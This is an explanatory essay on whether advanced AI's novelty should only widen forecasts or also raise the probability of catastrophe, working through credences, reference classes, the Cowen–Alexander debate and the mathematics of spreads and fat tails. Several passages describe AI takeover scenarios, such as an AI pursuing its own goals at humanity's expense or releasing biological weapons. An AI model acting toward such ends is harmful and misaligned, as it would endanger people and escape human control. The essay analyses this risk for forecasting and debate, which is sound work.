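# Should AI's Novelty Widen Uncertainty or Raise the Probability of Catastrophe?

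## What the dispute is about

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that would outperform people at almost any intellectual task, has no close precedent. Some people conclude from this that anything could happen, whether wonderful or terrible. The economist Tyler Cowen took roughly this view when he recommended "radical agnosticism" in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Others start from the same premise and conclude that humanity will probably die, because most of what a powerful machine might do with the world would leave no place for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, has argued for something close to this. The two sides disagree about whether the lack of precedent should only make a forecast more uncertain or should also raise the probability of catastrophe.

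On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof working with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities AI would need to speed up AI research are also improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

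### Credences and a line of outcomes

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a percentage or as a number from 0 (certainty that an event will not happen) to 1 (certainty that it will). People can hold credences about events that have never happened before. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10 to 25% for something going badly wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Both figures appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The blogger Scott Alexander gives 33% for human extinction in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Researchers often call such a number a person's P(doom).

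The usual check on someone's credences is calibration. If a forecaster makes 100 predictions at 50% confidence, around 50 of them should come true, as a discussion of forecasting from the Future of Life Institute explains. But a forecaster can come close to calibration by answering 50% to everything. A useful forecaster also gives high and low probabilities to the right events.

A probability distribution divides a person's total belief, which adds up to 1, among all the possible outcomes, whereas a single credence covers only one event. For AI, the outcomes can be simplified to five points on a line, running from the worst on the left to the best on the right: extinction or permanent loss of control (−2), serious but recoverable harm (−1), a world much as now (0), a clear improvement (+1) and flourishing beyond anything in history (+2).

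Suppose a forecaster gives the five stops, from left to right, 2%, 18%, 60%, 18% and 2%. The mean of this distribution is its average outcome. To find it, multiply each score by its probability and add the results:

(−2 × 0.02) + (−1 × 0.18) + (0 × 0.60) + (1 × 0.18) + (2 × 0.02) = 0.

The variance measures how far belief spreads around the mean. To calculate it, we square each stop's distance from the mean, multiply by the stop's probability and add up the results, which gives 0.52 here. A forecaster who was sure the world would stay much as it is now would have a variance of 0. The tails are the far ends of the distribution, where outcomes are extreme and usually improbable, and the forecaster in our example puts 2% in each. We chose the scores for convenience, and someone who thought extinction far more than twice as bad as a recoverable disaster would space the stops differently and get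 a different mean from the same probabilities.

Outcomes to the left of a mark between −2 and −1 on the line count as catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The probability of catastrophe is the share of belief to the left of that mark, which is 2% in the example.

An outcome's side of the mark depends on whether the harm is permanent, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a disaster's immediate severity from its effect on humanity's future potential, and notes that people could permanently lose meaningful agency through gradual institutional change. That outcome falls to the left of the mark, while a war that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors able to rebuild falls to the right. In practice, the two kinds of disaster lie on a spectrum, as the physicist and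 writer Michael Nielsen observes in *ASI existential risk* (2025), because a catastrophe that kills "only" part of humanity may set off wars or a breakdown of infrastructure that kill the rest.

People who quote a P(doom) define "doom" differently. Some include the collapse of civilisation, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), while others count only extinction or permanent disempowerment. Alexander's 33% is for extinction and Bengio's 20% is for a "catastrophic" outcome, so the gap between their views may be wider or narrower than it looks.

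The best-known survey figures are also easy to misread. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them answered a question about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A gap that large implies that a minority of very worried researchers pulled the mean up. The figures describe how opinions vary across people, not how any one person distributes probability over outcomes. They also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which cites these figures, reports a mean of 50.5% when a similar question was put to a Harvard audience before a discussion of the subject. Among the paper's explanations are that the audience was self-selected and that AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys.

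### Why a lack of precedent matters

Most forecasts rely on past events. An insurer pricing a fire policy counts how many similar houses burned in earlier years and bases the estimate on that frequency. The insurer then adjusts for details such as an old boiler or a nearby fire station, usually by a small amount.

Some questions about AI allow this kind of forecast. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software task that the best model would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was then about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. That trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a figure below about 15 and a 20% chance of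 one above about 40. The forecast was based on years of measurements, but it still looked wrong within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published that March, Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative, because a newer model had already reached an estimated 12 hours. Measurements had also become so noisy that the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

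Nobody has a series like that for AI catastrophe. No earlier civilisation has left a record of building machines more capable than itself, so estimates rest on theoretical argument and expert judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that there is no standard method for turning these into a number. In this dispute, "novelty" means the lack of past cases similar enough to supply a trustworthy frequency.

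A forecaster can still look for past cases that are roughly similar, but several kinds of case qualify. The same event belongs to many classes, and each class yields a different probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) distinguishes two versions of it. One is a problem for theories that claim every event has a single true probability, and the other is the everyday question of which class to choose.

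A forecast about AI can depend entirely on the choice of reference class, as two examples from Alexander show. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture and none of them has killed everyone, which suggests a base rate (the frequency in the chosen class) of about 0%. According to Alexander, our ancestors also gave way about a dozen times to a more intelligent successor species, which wiped out its predecessor each time. That suggests a base rate of about 100%. Neither class is absurd or obviously the right one, since AI is an invention and may also be a more intelligent successor. To prefer one class, a forecaster has to argue about which resemblance matters, and the forecast then rests on that argument rather than on the frequency.

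Calling AI unprecedented weakens past cases as a basis for estimating the risk without providing a new basis. In Nielsen's account, people rely instead on simplified models of how events would go, and informed people can believe different models in good faith. He compares the present debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about warming from different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s.

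Novelty is also a matter of degree, and someone who asserts it has already made a forecast. Justin Weinberg argues in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* that Cowen makes a bold prediction when he holds that AI's effects will be as unpredictable as those of fire or the printing press. Weinberg adds that speculation can be worthwhile without certainty, and cites a 1950 magazine article about life in the year 2000. The article loosely predicted some of the technology but assumed that a housewife would still do the cleaning. Some features of an unfamiliar future are evidently easier to foresee than others, and knowing that the future is unprecedented does not help a forecaster identify them.

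### Three different claims about novelty

When someone says that a forecast should change because AI is unprecedented, they could mean that the distribution should be wider, that its centre should move, or that we should put less trust in whatever number the forecast gives. The line of outcomes shows the difference between the first two. The top row below is the forecast from earlier, and the other two rows show how it might change.

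| Forecast | −2 (catastrophe) | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 18% | 60% | 18% | 2% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Wider | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0 | 1.30 |
| Moved towards harm | 10% | 50% | 35% | 4% | 1% | −0.64 | 0.57 |

In the wider forecast, probability has moved from the middle to both ends in equal amounts, so the average outcome is unchanged but the variance has more than doubled. This is the natural reading of "anything could happen". *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most capable AI systems, describes the field in a way that fits this reading, with both extraordinary benefits and unprecedented harms in prospect.

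In the bottom row, the variance has hardly changed and the centre has moved left. A forecaster can justify that move only with a further premise about which way unfamiliar things tend to go. The forum post *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* offers one. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities.) If a company's security engineers do not understand the system they are supposed to protect, that is a reason to think the system is less secure, and the post applies the same reasoning to AI researchers who cannot say what their systems will do. Someone who thinks that major technologies have mostly turned out well, and that AI belongs among them, has a reason to move the centre to the right instead.

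Both altered forecasts put 10% on catastrophe, so two people can quote the same P(doom) and mean quite different things by it. Only the rest of the distribution shows the difference. The person with the wider forecast considers unprecedented flourishing as likely as catastrophe, while the other gives such flourishing almost no probability.

The remaining claim is about how well the evidence supports any particular figure. A forecaster may write down 10% and add that the evidence would have supported 1% or 40% about as well. Calibration is little help here, because checking it takes many forecasts, and human extinction would supply at most one case and leave nobody to check it. *Dark Speculation* raises a more basic difficulty. In standard probability theory, a distribution needs a set of events that do not overlap and that somebody can describe, but AI might cause many harms that nobody has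 yet imagined. Some theorists respond by replacing the single number with a range of probabilities. Doubt about the figures does not make the true prospects better or worse. It also does not widen the distribution in the sense of the table, because someone can hold a wide distribution and still be quite sure that 10% is the right figure for each end.

People easily confuse these claims because "we have no idea" can express any of them. Alexander calls one such confusion the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to infer "it will be fine" from "the situation is completely uncertain". "We have no idea, so we will probably die" also doesn't follow without a further premise, but those who draw this conclusion believe they have one. Their case is partly about how to assign probabilities without evidence, for which philosophers and statisticians have proposed rules such as the principle of indifference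 and maximum entropy. It is also partly about what kind of thing advanced AI will be.

### Goal-directed optimizers

A goal-directed optimizer is a system that searches for and carries out the actions that best achieve some goal. A self-driving taxi is a modest example. Given a destination, it compares routes, drives the quickest and finds another if a road closes. The "goal" is only the standard by which the system ranks results, so an optimizer need not be conscious or malicious. A more capable optimizer would consider more kinds of action, predict their effects further ahead and get around more obstacles.

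Nielsen gives commercial reasons to expect that developers will build advanced AI along these lines. Personal assistants, trading systems and military robots do their jobs better when they can act on their own initiative. Investors profit from that, at least in the short run, and developers find such systems satisfying to make. He argues that markets reward this independence but don't reward safety to the same degree.

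Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. His interviewer replied that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude seem to be trying to help most of the time. Whether more powerful systems would still try to help, or would pursue goals in which people have no part, depends on how training shapes an AI, and the technology's novelty does not settle that question.

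AI could lead to catastrophe even without having aims of its own. Nielsen thinks the emphasis on machines with their own aims is a mistake. His main concern is the power that advanced AI would give, for instance by making it much easier to design a lethal virus. That power would be dangerous whether a machine or a person used it.

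## The argument that novelty cuts both ways

The symmetry argument holds that novelty widens uncertainty towards good and bad outcomes alike. It runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI has no close precedent.
2. Without a precedent, confident and narrow forecasts of its effects lose their grounds.
3. This loss bears equally on forecasts of good outcomes and forecasts of bad ones.
4. So a forecaster's distribution should widen on both sides.
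5. So novelty alone is no reason to raise the probability of catastrophe.

Many people who follow AI would accept something like (4). *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September of that year that "the wonders and terrors are here".

People who reason from base rates dispute (1). *Red teaming existential risk from AI* points out that the base rate for human extinction is zero and recommends starting any estimate of the threat from technology there. This treats AI as one more technology, so the forecast stays narrow and reassuring. Those who expect catastrophe usually dispute (2) or (3). They may think that some general facts about very capable machines hold however unfamiliar the details are, or that most of the possibilities we don't know about are bad. Some optimists dispute (3) in the opposite direction, saying that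 people foresee disasters more easily than remedies. Anyone who denies that such outcomes have probabilities will reject (4), since there would be no distribution to widen.

The step from (4) to (5) can also be disputed, because widening the forecast in the five-point example raised the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 10%. A defender of (5) has to reply that the probability of flourishing rose just as much, so novelty did not favour catastrophe over flourishing.

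One reason to accept (5) is that an argument from novelty to catastrophe would apply to almost anything new. In Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economist Noah Smith observes that people can make such arguments about synthetic biology, social media and video games. He adds that universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have doomed humanity to dwindle away. Smith has since raised his own estimate of the risk from AI, which he discussed on Liron Shapira's programme Doom Debates. This is consistent with his earlier point, because someone who rejects the argument from novelty can still worry about AI for other reasons.

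### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Tyler Cowen's March 2023 essay on Marginal Revolution is the best-known statement of the agnostic view. The Free Press reprinted it almost unchanged in the week that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google. Hinton was warning developers not to scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

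Cowen starts by claiming that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change, and that AI will change that. He writes that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suggests that it had a part in the Wars of Religion. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, if imperfectly, but that no one is good at predicting the longer-term effects, including the pessimist Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. This is close to premise (3), since the same ignorance undermines both men's forecasts.

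Cowen still expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he says that anyone replaying history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat". Those judgements rest on a reference class of earlier technologies, not on ignorance. That class is biased towards good outcomes, because nobody would be alive to look back on a technology that had killed everyone.

Cowen's main conclusion is stronger than (5), which is only that novelty is not a reason to expect catastrophe. Someone could accept (5) and still put catastrophe at 40% because of how AI systems behave in experiments. Cowen writes that under radical agnosticism "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", and that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like every other future people imagine. If he is right that extinction belongs among the unlikely scenarios, the 40% estimate is wrong whatever the evidence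 for it.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, describes a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote. In mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Almost anyone would call that exact sequence improbable, but extinction caused by AI is a much broader event. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end in it. According to Pinker, Alexander has put that total at between one in five and one in three. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports that Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman have written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone, with examples in each class. If there were a hundred scenarios with a 1% chance each, and 30 of them ended in extinction,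 the chance of extinction would be 30%, although the number of scenarios depends on how one divides the outcomes.

Cowen also argues that people talk themselves into expecting disaster because it is easier to destroy than to create. Destruction is therefore easy to describe ("boom!"), while a good future is hard to picture as a working whole. The longer people discuss an open future, he says, the more pessimistic they become. This difficulty imagining good futures is a reason to discount gloomy forecasts. But if destroying things really is easier than creating them, a powerful new technology might do great harm more readily than great good, which counts against premise (3).

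In 2026 Cowen still describes AI as a break with everything his audiences have known. Fortune (2026) reported that in May he told an audience that nobody present was old enough to have lived through a radical technological revolution, and that virtually all of them would have jobs very different from the ones they had expected. He has also made some fairly definite forecasts. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) relays a description of a keynote in which he argued that "human bottlenecks" would limit AI's effect on economic growth to a rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. That is a precise forecast for someone who thinks the effects of radical technologies are unforeseeable, though Cowen could answer that he means the next few years, where he allows some prediction.

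He called the smartest AI systems very Western and "made in our image" on the geopolitics podcast The Long Game (*AI With a Western Soul*, 2026). If that is true, it is a reason to expect such systems to share some human values. But it is also a claim about what AI is like, so a radical agnostic is not entitled to rely on it for long-run reassurance.

Cowen has also pressed people worried about AI for better evidence. In a conversation summarized in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that they needed a more convincing case, and by September 2026 he was challenging them to make forecasts that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI is mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. They believe that AI will transform the world and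 that this carries some chance of extinction, and the first belief matters far more to an investor. Share prices are therefore a poor test of the symmetry argument, because investors can profit from expecting enormous change but could not collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In his response on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accuses Cowen of the safe uncertainty fallacy. He argues that if astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the situation would be extremely uncertain, but it would be absurd to conclude that the ship definitely wouldn't kill us.

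Alexander then considers a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind, which is that the base rate for things killing humanity is so low that only strong evidence could outweigh it. He replies that nobody has a base rate for approaching starships, and that the competing base rates for AI range from about 0% to about 100%.

Or perhaps extinction is only one possibility among many. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium for their reactor or settle on Venus, or they might be long dead. Someone who listed a hundred possibilities could put the chance of extinction at 1%, and someone who listed more than two hundred could put it below 0.5%. These estimates hold only if all the possibilities are equally likely, and nothing guarantees that they are.

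A last possibility is to treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either.

These objections defeat anyone who infers safety from uncertainty, but it is less clear that Cowen does so. He says that society should "take the plunge", but his reasons include claims that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, that AI could help with other existential risks and that the alternative is Chinese leadership in AI. Someone could believe all of that and still think the danger is large. The objections apply better to Cowen's remark that existential risk is a "distant possibility" which should not impress anyone very much. As Alexander complains, the phrase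 could mean 1% or 33%, and it sounds reassuring without committing Cowen to a figure.

Statement (5) still holds in the starship example. People would fear the ship because it is enormous, its builders have technology far beyond ours, and it is heading here. If the astronomers had instead found an equally unprecedented rock drifting past at a great distance, hardly anyone would fear for the species. So the fear comes from beliefs about the ship, and the corresponding beliefs about AI concern its power and its goals. Alexander doesn't claim to get his own 33% from ignorance. He says that anyone whose estimate differs from 50% must be relying on something more than radical uncertainty and should present a specific case.

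Alexander's rule gives a probability of 50% to any statement we know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". If we applied it to "AI will cause human extinction", ignorance alone would be a reason for great alarm. The rule would also give 50% to "AI will end poverty for good" and to "AI will change very little". These probabilities add up to 150%, but at most one of the three statements can be true, so the total cannot exceed 100%.

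The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Cowen's essay almost line by line. He shares Cowen's enthusiasm for nearly every other technology and wants less regulation of most of them. He makes an exception for AI above a certain level of ability, because he thinks it would stop being a tool and become a rival intelligence.

Mowshowitz mainly disputes premise (2). He argues that a lack of precedent may rule out detailed forecasts but can still allow broad ones. An observer of the first humans to master fire could have predicted that they would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. He finds a similar prediction in the myth of Prometheus, in which the gods forbid humans to have fire because it would let them displace the gods. His broad forecast for AI is that something faster and more intelligent than people, able to copy itself and given a goal by somebody,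 will take control of the future. He thinks the details could vary a great deal without changing this result, so he rejects Cowen's picture of doom as one narrow story among many. The example of fire is a little too convenient, since it is easy to say what people could have predicted once the outcome is known. Still, it shows that someone could correctly forecast who would end up in charge without foreseeing the details.

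Mowshowitz also rejects premise (3), because he thinks most of the possible outcomes are terrible by human standards. But that claim about the outcomes would matter just as much if AI had many precedents.

Cowen expected critics to ask whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground is not an option, because the old stability is ending with or without AI. Mowshowitz replies that if everyone has to fly eventually, people should work on a safer plane. He also objects to treating a risk as almost zero because nobody has defined it.

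### Why forecasts might lean towards disaster

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more general reason for distrusting gloomy forecasts in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). According to Times Higher Education's review of the book, he separates prediction, which draws on present knowledge, from prophecy, which comes from an inability to imagine future knowledge. Deutsch thinks nobody can predict an outcome, or even its probability, when new ideas will affect it. Noah's Notes gives the example of people in 1900, who had not conceived of the internet or nuclear power and so did not even consider them unlikely.

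In a 2011 talk at Oxford, summarised in *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, Deutsch said that such prophecies are "going to be biased towards bad outcomes". His reason is that a forecaster with today's knowledge can see many of the coming problems but few of the solutions, because people have not invented them yet. One of his examples is Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply.

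Readers of that summary reasonably objected that people who believe their own forecasts are too pessimistic can correct them, for instance by setting aside some probability for a technical solution that nobody has thought of. After that, they have no reason to expect the future to be better than they forecast. Deutsch's point may then justify one correction, but he gives no way to tell how large it should be. Unimagined knowledge can also be dangerous. The people of 1900 had not conceived of nuclear weapons either. Survivors of a famine can improve their farming, but an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so a solution would have to arrive beforehand.

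Deutsch's argument also supports a conclusion other than symmetry. If forecasts lean towards disaster, forecasters should move the centre of the distribution towards good outcomes, which contradicts premise (3). And if the future has no probabilities, (4) has no distribution to widen. His argument still helps the symmetry argument in a smaller way, because when someone can list 20 ways for AI to go wrong and only two ways to prevent them, the difference may partly reflect what people can imagine today.

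Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, noticed something similar in the philosopher Toby Ord's ranking of threats to humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). He observed that concern about a risk tends to rise with how hard it is to analyse. Climate scientists have models with some record of success and evidence about how people and other species coped with earlier temperature changes. When Garfinkel wrote, people studying misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) had mostly loose analogies, abstract arguments and observations of systems that might differ greatly from later ones. They also had one past case of intelligence emerging, human evolution, but it was different in important ways.

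Garfinkel suggests how this could happen even if AI were no more dangerous than the other risks. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably put a 10% chance on it ending in disaster by default. There is perhaps a 90% chance that understanding the threat much better would make that person less worried. When researchers can analyse a risk, they gain that understanding and the worry usually falls. They have not yet done so for AI, so the estimate stays near 10%.

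These numbers may look inconsistent, because they describe someone who expects to become less worried but refuses to become less worried now. They can fit together, though. Suppose that clearer understanding would lower the estimate to 1% in nine cases out of ten. In the remaining case it would have to raise the estimate to 91%, because

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 91%) = 10%.

The person keeps the estimate at 10% because of the small chance of very bad news. So Garfinkel says that people can be rational to worry more about AI than about better-understood risks, even if learning more would probably show that they had worried too much.

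His observation supports (5), since it explains how AI could top a list of dangers without evidence that AI is the worst of them. It also shows how much depends on the starting estimate. According to Garfinkel, some people start near 50% and want evidence before lowering their estimate, while he and others start low and wait for arguments to raise theirs. If the subject stays hard to analyse, the two groups may keep disagreeing for a long time.

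### Agnosticism and the remaining danger

A short essay, *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, recommends "deep agnosticism" about where the risk comes from but still finds reason for concern. Its first premise is that AI is likely to change every aspect of life, within a short time, more than anything has since the dawn of our species. Its second is that rapid and dramatic change is difficult to steer precisely, especially when the technology is very new and powerful countries, companies, individuals and AIs have conflicting interests. It concludes that AI could change the world in ways extremely bad for human flourishing. The essay gives no probability and calls arguments over the exact P(doom) distracting.

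"Could" is a weak word, and a sceptic may say that almost anything could happen. The essay's conclusion is weaker than its title suggests. But an agnostic can't easily dismiss the danger, because premise (2) of the symmetry argument also applies to comforting forecasts. Putting the probability of catastrophe at one in a million requires a confident, narrow forecast of safety, and a lack of precedent undermines such forecasts. So an agnostic can accept (5) and deny that novelty adds to the danger, but still have no grounds for thinking the danger tiny.

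The essay's practical advice does not depend on any theory of how AI might kill people. It calls for peace, the rule of law, a deeper understanding of the technology, and governments and AI companies that can respond sensibly to surprises. It also suggests letting AIs make mutually beneficial trade agreements with people.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar argument in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He thinks reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within five years. He argues that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, so even a 1% chance of building it within a decade calls for urgent research and precautions. The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, and Chappell does not say how likely it would then be to kill us.

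One reader objected that superintelligence might appear in any of many decades, so the chance of it appearing in any particular one is much less than 1%. Chappell answered that it is more likely to appear in decades of extraordinary progress in AI, and the advances of 2026 have strengthened that answer. The reader also doubted that more safety research would help, arguing that many people already work on the problem and that nobody can study a technology before it exists. Those doubts concern the value of the research and don't change the size of the danger.

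The mathematician Timothy Gowers is an agnostic of this sort. He wrote in October 2026 that he was "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position on extinction risk. He had still agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

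## What wider uncertainty does to the probability of catastrophe

Widening a forecast can raise the probability of catastrophe, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Greater uncertainty should make someone who expected AI to be fairly harmless more worried, and someone who was nearly sure of disaster less worried. So the claim that novelty makes the future more uncertain is compatible with the claim that it makes catastrophe more likely, and an optimist who accepts one will usually have to accept the other.

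### Widening a bell curve

Five points on a line are too few to show how large the effect can be. The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, lets outcomes take any value. Two numbers fix its shape. The mean, m, is the centre, and the spread, s, is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). About two thirds of the probability lies within one s of the centre. If every outcome below some threshold c counts as catastrophe, then

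P(catastrophe) = Φ((c − m) / s).

The fraction in brackets is the distance from the centre to the threshold, measured in spreads. The function Φ (capital phi) turns that distance into a probability. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 that lies to the left of z. Half the curve lies to the left of its centre, so Φ(0) is 50%. Φ(−1) is about 16%, and Φ(−3) is about 0.13%.

Suppose, on a new scale, that catastrophe begins at −3 and an equally extreme benefit begins at +3. A forecaster with centre m = 0 and spread s = 1 gives catastrophe a probability of 0.13%. If the spread doubles to 2, the catastrophe threshold is only 3/2 = 1.5 spreads from the centre, so the probability rises to Φ(−1.5), or about 6.7%. The table shows this case and several others.

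| Forecast | m | s | Catastrophe (below −3) | Extreme benefit (above +3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and narrow | 0 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Neutral, wider | 0 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Neutral, wider still | 0 | 3 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Moved towards harm | −1 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Gloomy and narrow | −4 | 1 | 84% | almost 0 |
| Gloomy, wider | −4 | 2 | 69% | 0.02% |
| Gloomy, wider still | −4 | 4 | 60% | 4% |

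Doubling the neutral forecaster's spread multiplies the probability of catastrophe by about 50. Moving the centre one unit towards harm without widening the curve raises that probability less, but it almost eliminates the chance of extreme benefit. Someone who reports a higher P(doom) because "anything could happen" should therefore also report a higher chance of extreme benefit. If that chance has not risen, the forecaster has also changed the curve in some other way, such as by moving its centre towards harm.

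The gloomy forecaster's centre is already past the catastrophe threshold, so widening the distribution lowers the probability of catastrophe. For both forecasters, that probability approaches 50% as the spread grows but never crosses it, because half of the curve always lies on each side of the centre. To reach Scott Alexander's 33% by widening alone, the neutral forecaster would need a spread of nearly 7 and would also have to give 33% to extreme benefit. To reach near-certain doom, the neutral forecaster would need a reason to move the centre.

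These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured m or s for AI. The bell curve also makes the probability of extreme events fall too quickly as the forecast narrows.

### Spreads that leave the average alone

Economists have a more general definition of widening that doesn't depend on the bell curve. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) asked when one uncertain quantity is riskier than another with the same average. One natural answer is that the riskier distribution is the other one with some probability moved from the middle to both tails, without changing the mean. They called this a mean-preserving spread.

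They proved that two other natural definitions of "riskier" give the same ranking. Under the first, a riskier quantity is equivalent to the original plus "noise", a random disturbance that averages zero whatever the original value. Under the second, every risk-averse person would prefer the original to the riskier quantity. A risk-averse person gains less from each further step up than from the one before it, which is also why equal tails may matter unequally in a decision. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, later corrected an error in one step of the proof and found that all the conclusions still held.

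The noise description is close to premise (3) of the symmetry argument, that a lack of precedent bears equally on good and bad forecasts. A forecaster starts with the original forecast and admits that unknown influences could push the result either way, but has no reason to think they push harder in one direction on average. However, influences that balance on average can still produce unequal tails. The line of outcomes from −2 (catastrophe) to +2 (unprecedented flourishing) shows two ways the symmetry can fail.

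| Forecast | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 18% | 60% | 18% | 2% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Moderate spread | 2% | 28% | 40% | 28% | 2% | 0 | 0.72 |
| Lopsided spread | 6% | 18% | 48% | 26% | 2% | 0 | 0.76 |

In the moderate spread, all the extra probability goes to recoverable harm and ordinary improvement, so the forecast is more uncertain but the probability of catastrophe stays at 2%. Someone might hold this view if they concluded that AI will disrupt the economy in ways nobody can foresee but has no plausible way to kill everyone.

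The lopsided spread triples the probability of catastrophe and adds nothing to the probability of unprecedented flourishing. The average stays at 0 because a larger amount of probability has moved a shorter distance toward better outcomes. Someone might reasonably expect AI to bring many moderate gains and a small chance of ruin. The symmetry argument therefore has to assume that wider uncertainty adds similar amounts of probability to both extremes, not just that it leaves the average unchanged.

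Rothschild and Stiglitz's work also explains why wider uncertainty can lower the gloomy forecaster's probability of catastrophe. A single mean-preserving spread has a crossing point. The chance of an outcome below a given threshold rises or stays the same if the threshold is to the left of that point, and falls or stays the same if it is to the right. For the bell curve, the crossing point is the mean. Several spreads in sequence can produce a more complicated pattern, so a forecaster has to check where the probability moved. Comparing variances is not enough. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that one distribution can have a greater variance than another without being riskier in their sense.

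### Not knowing how wide the forecast should be

So far each forecaster has known the spread, which is hard to believe with an unprecedented technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks that s is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of an outcome below −3 is 0.13% if s is 1 and 15.9% if s is 3, so the forecaster's probability is the average, 8.0%. A forecaster who was sure that s was 2 would say 6.7%. The relative difference grows for more extreme outcomes. For an outcome below −6, the unsure forecaster would say 1.1% and the sure one 0.13%.

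Averaging over a range of possible spreads can produce Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails than the normal curve. The more evidence there is about the spread, the more "degrees of freedom" the distribution has and the closer it is to normal. A forecaster who knew the centre but had to estimate the spread from three past cases would use three degrees of freedom, given a standard assumption about which spreads were plausible beforehand. In its standard form, this distribution puts about 2.9% of the probability below −3 and another 2.9% above +3, more than 20 times as much as a normal curve with a spread of 1.

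Part of this increase comes from greater variance, not from the shape of the tails. The t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a variance of 3, and a bell curve with the same variance puts even more, about 4.2%, below −3. Below −6, though, the t distribution has about 0.46%, while that bell curve has about 0.03%. Doubt about the spread therefore matters most to someone who thinks catastrophe lies a long way from what experience suggests. Such doubt also increases the chance of extreme benefit by the same amount.

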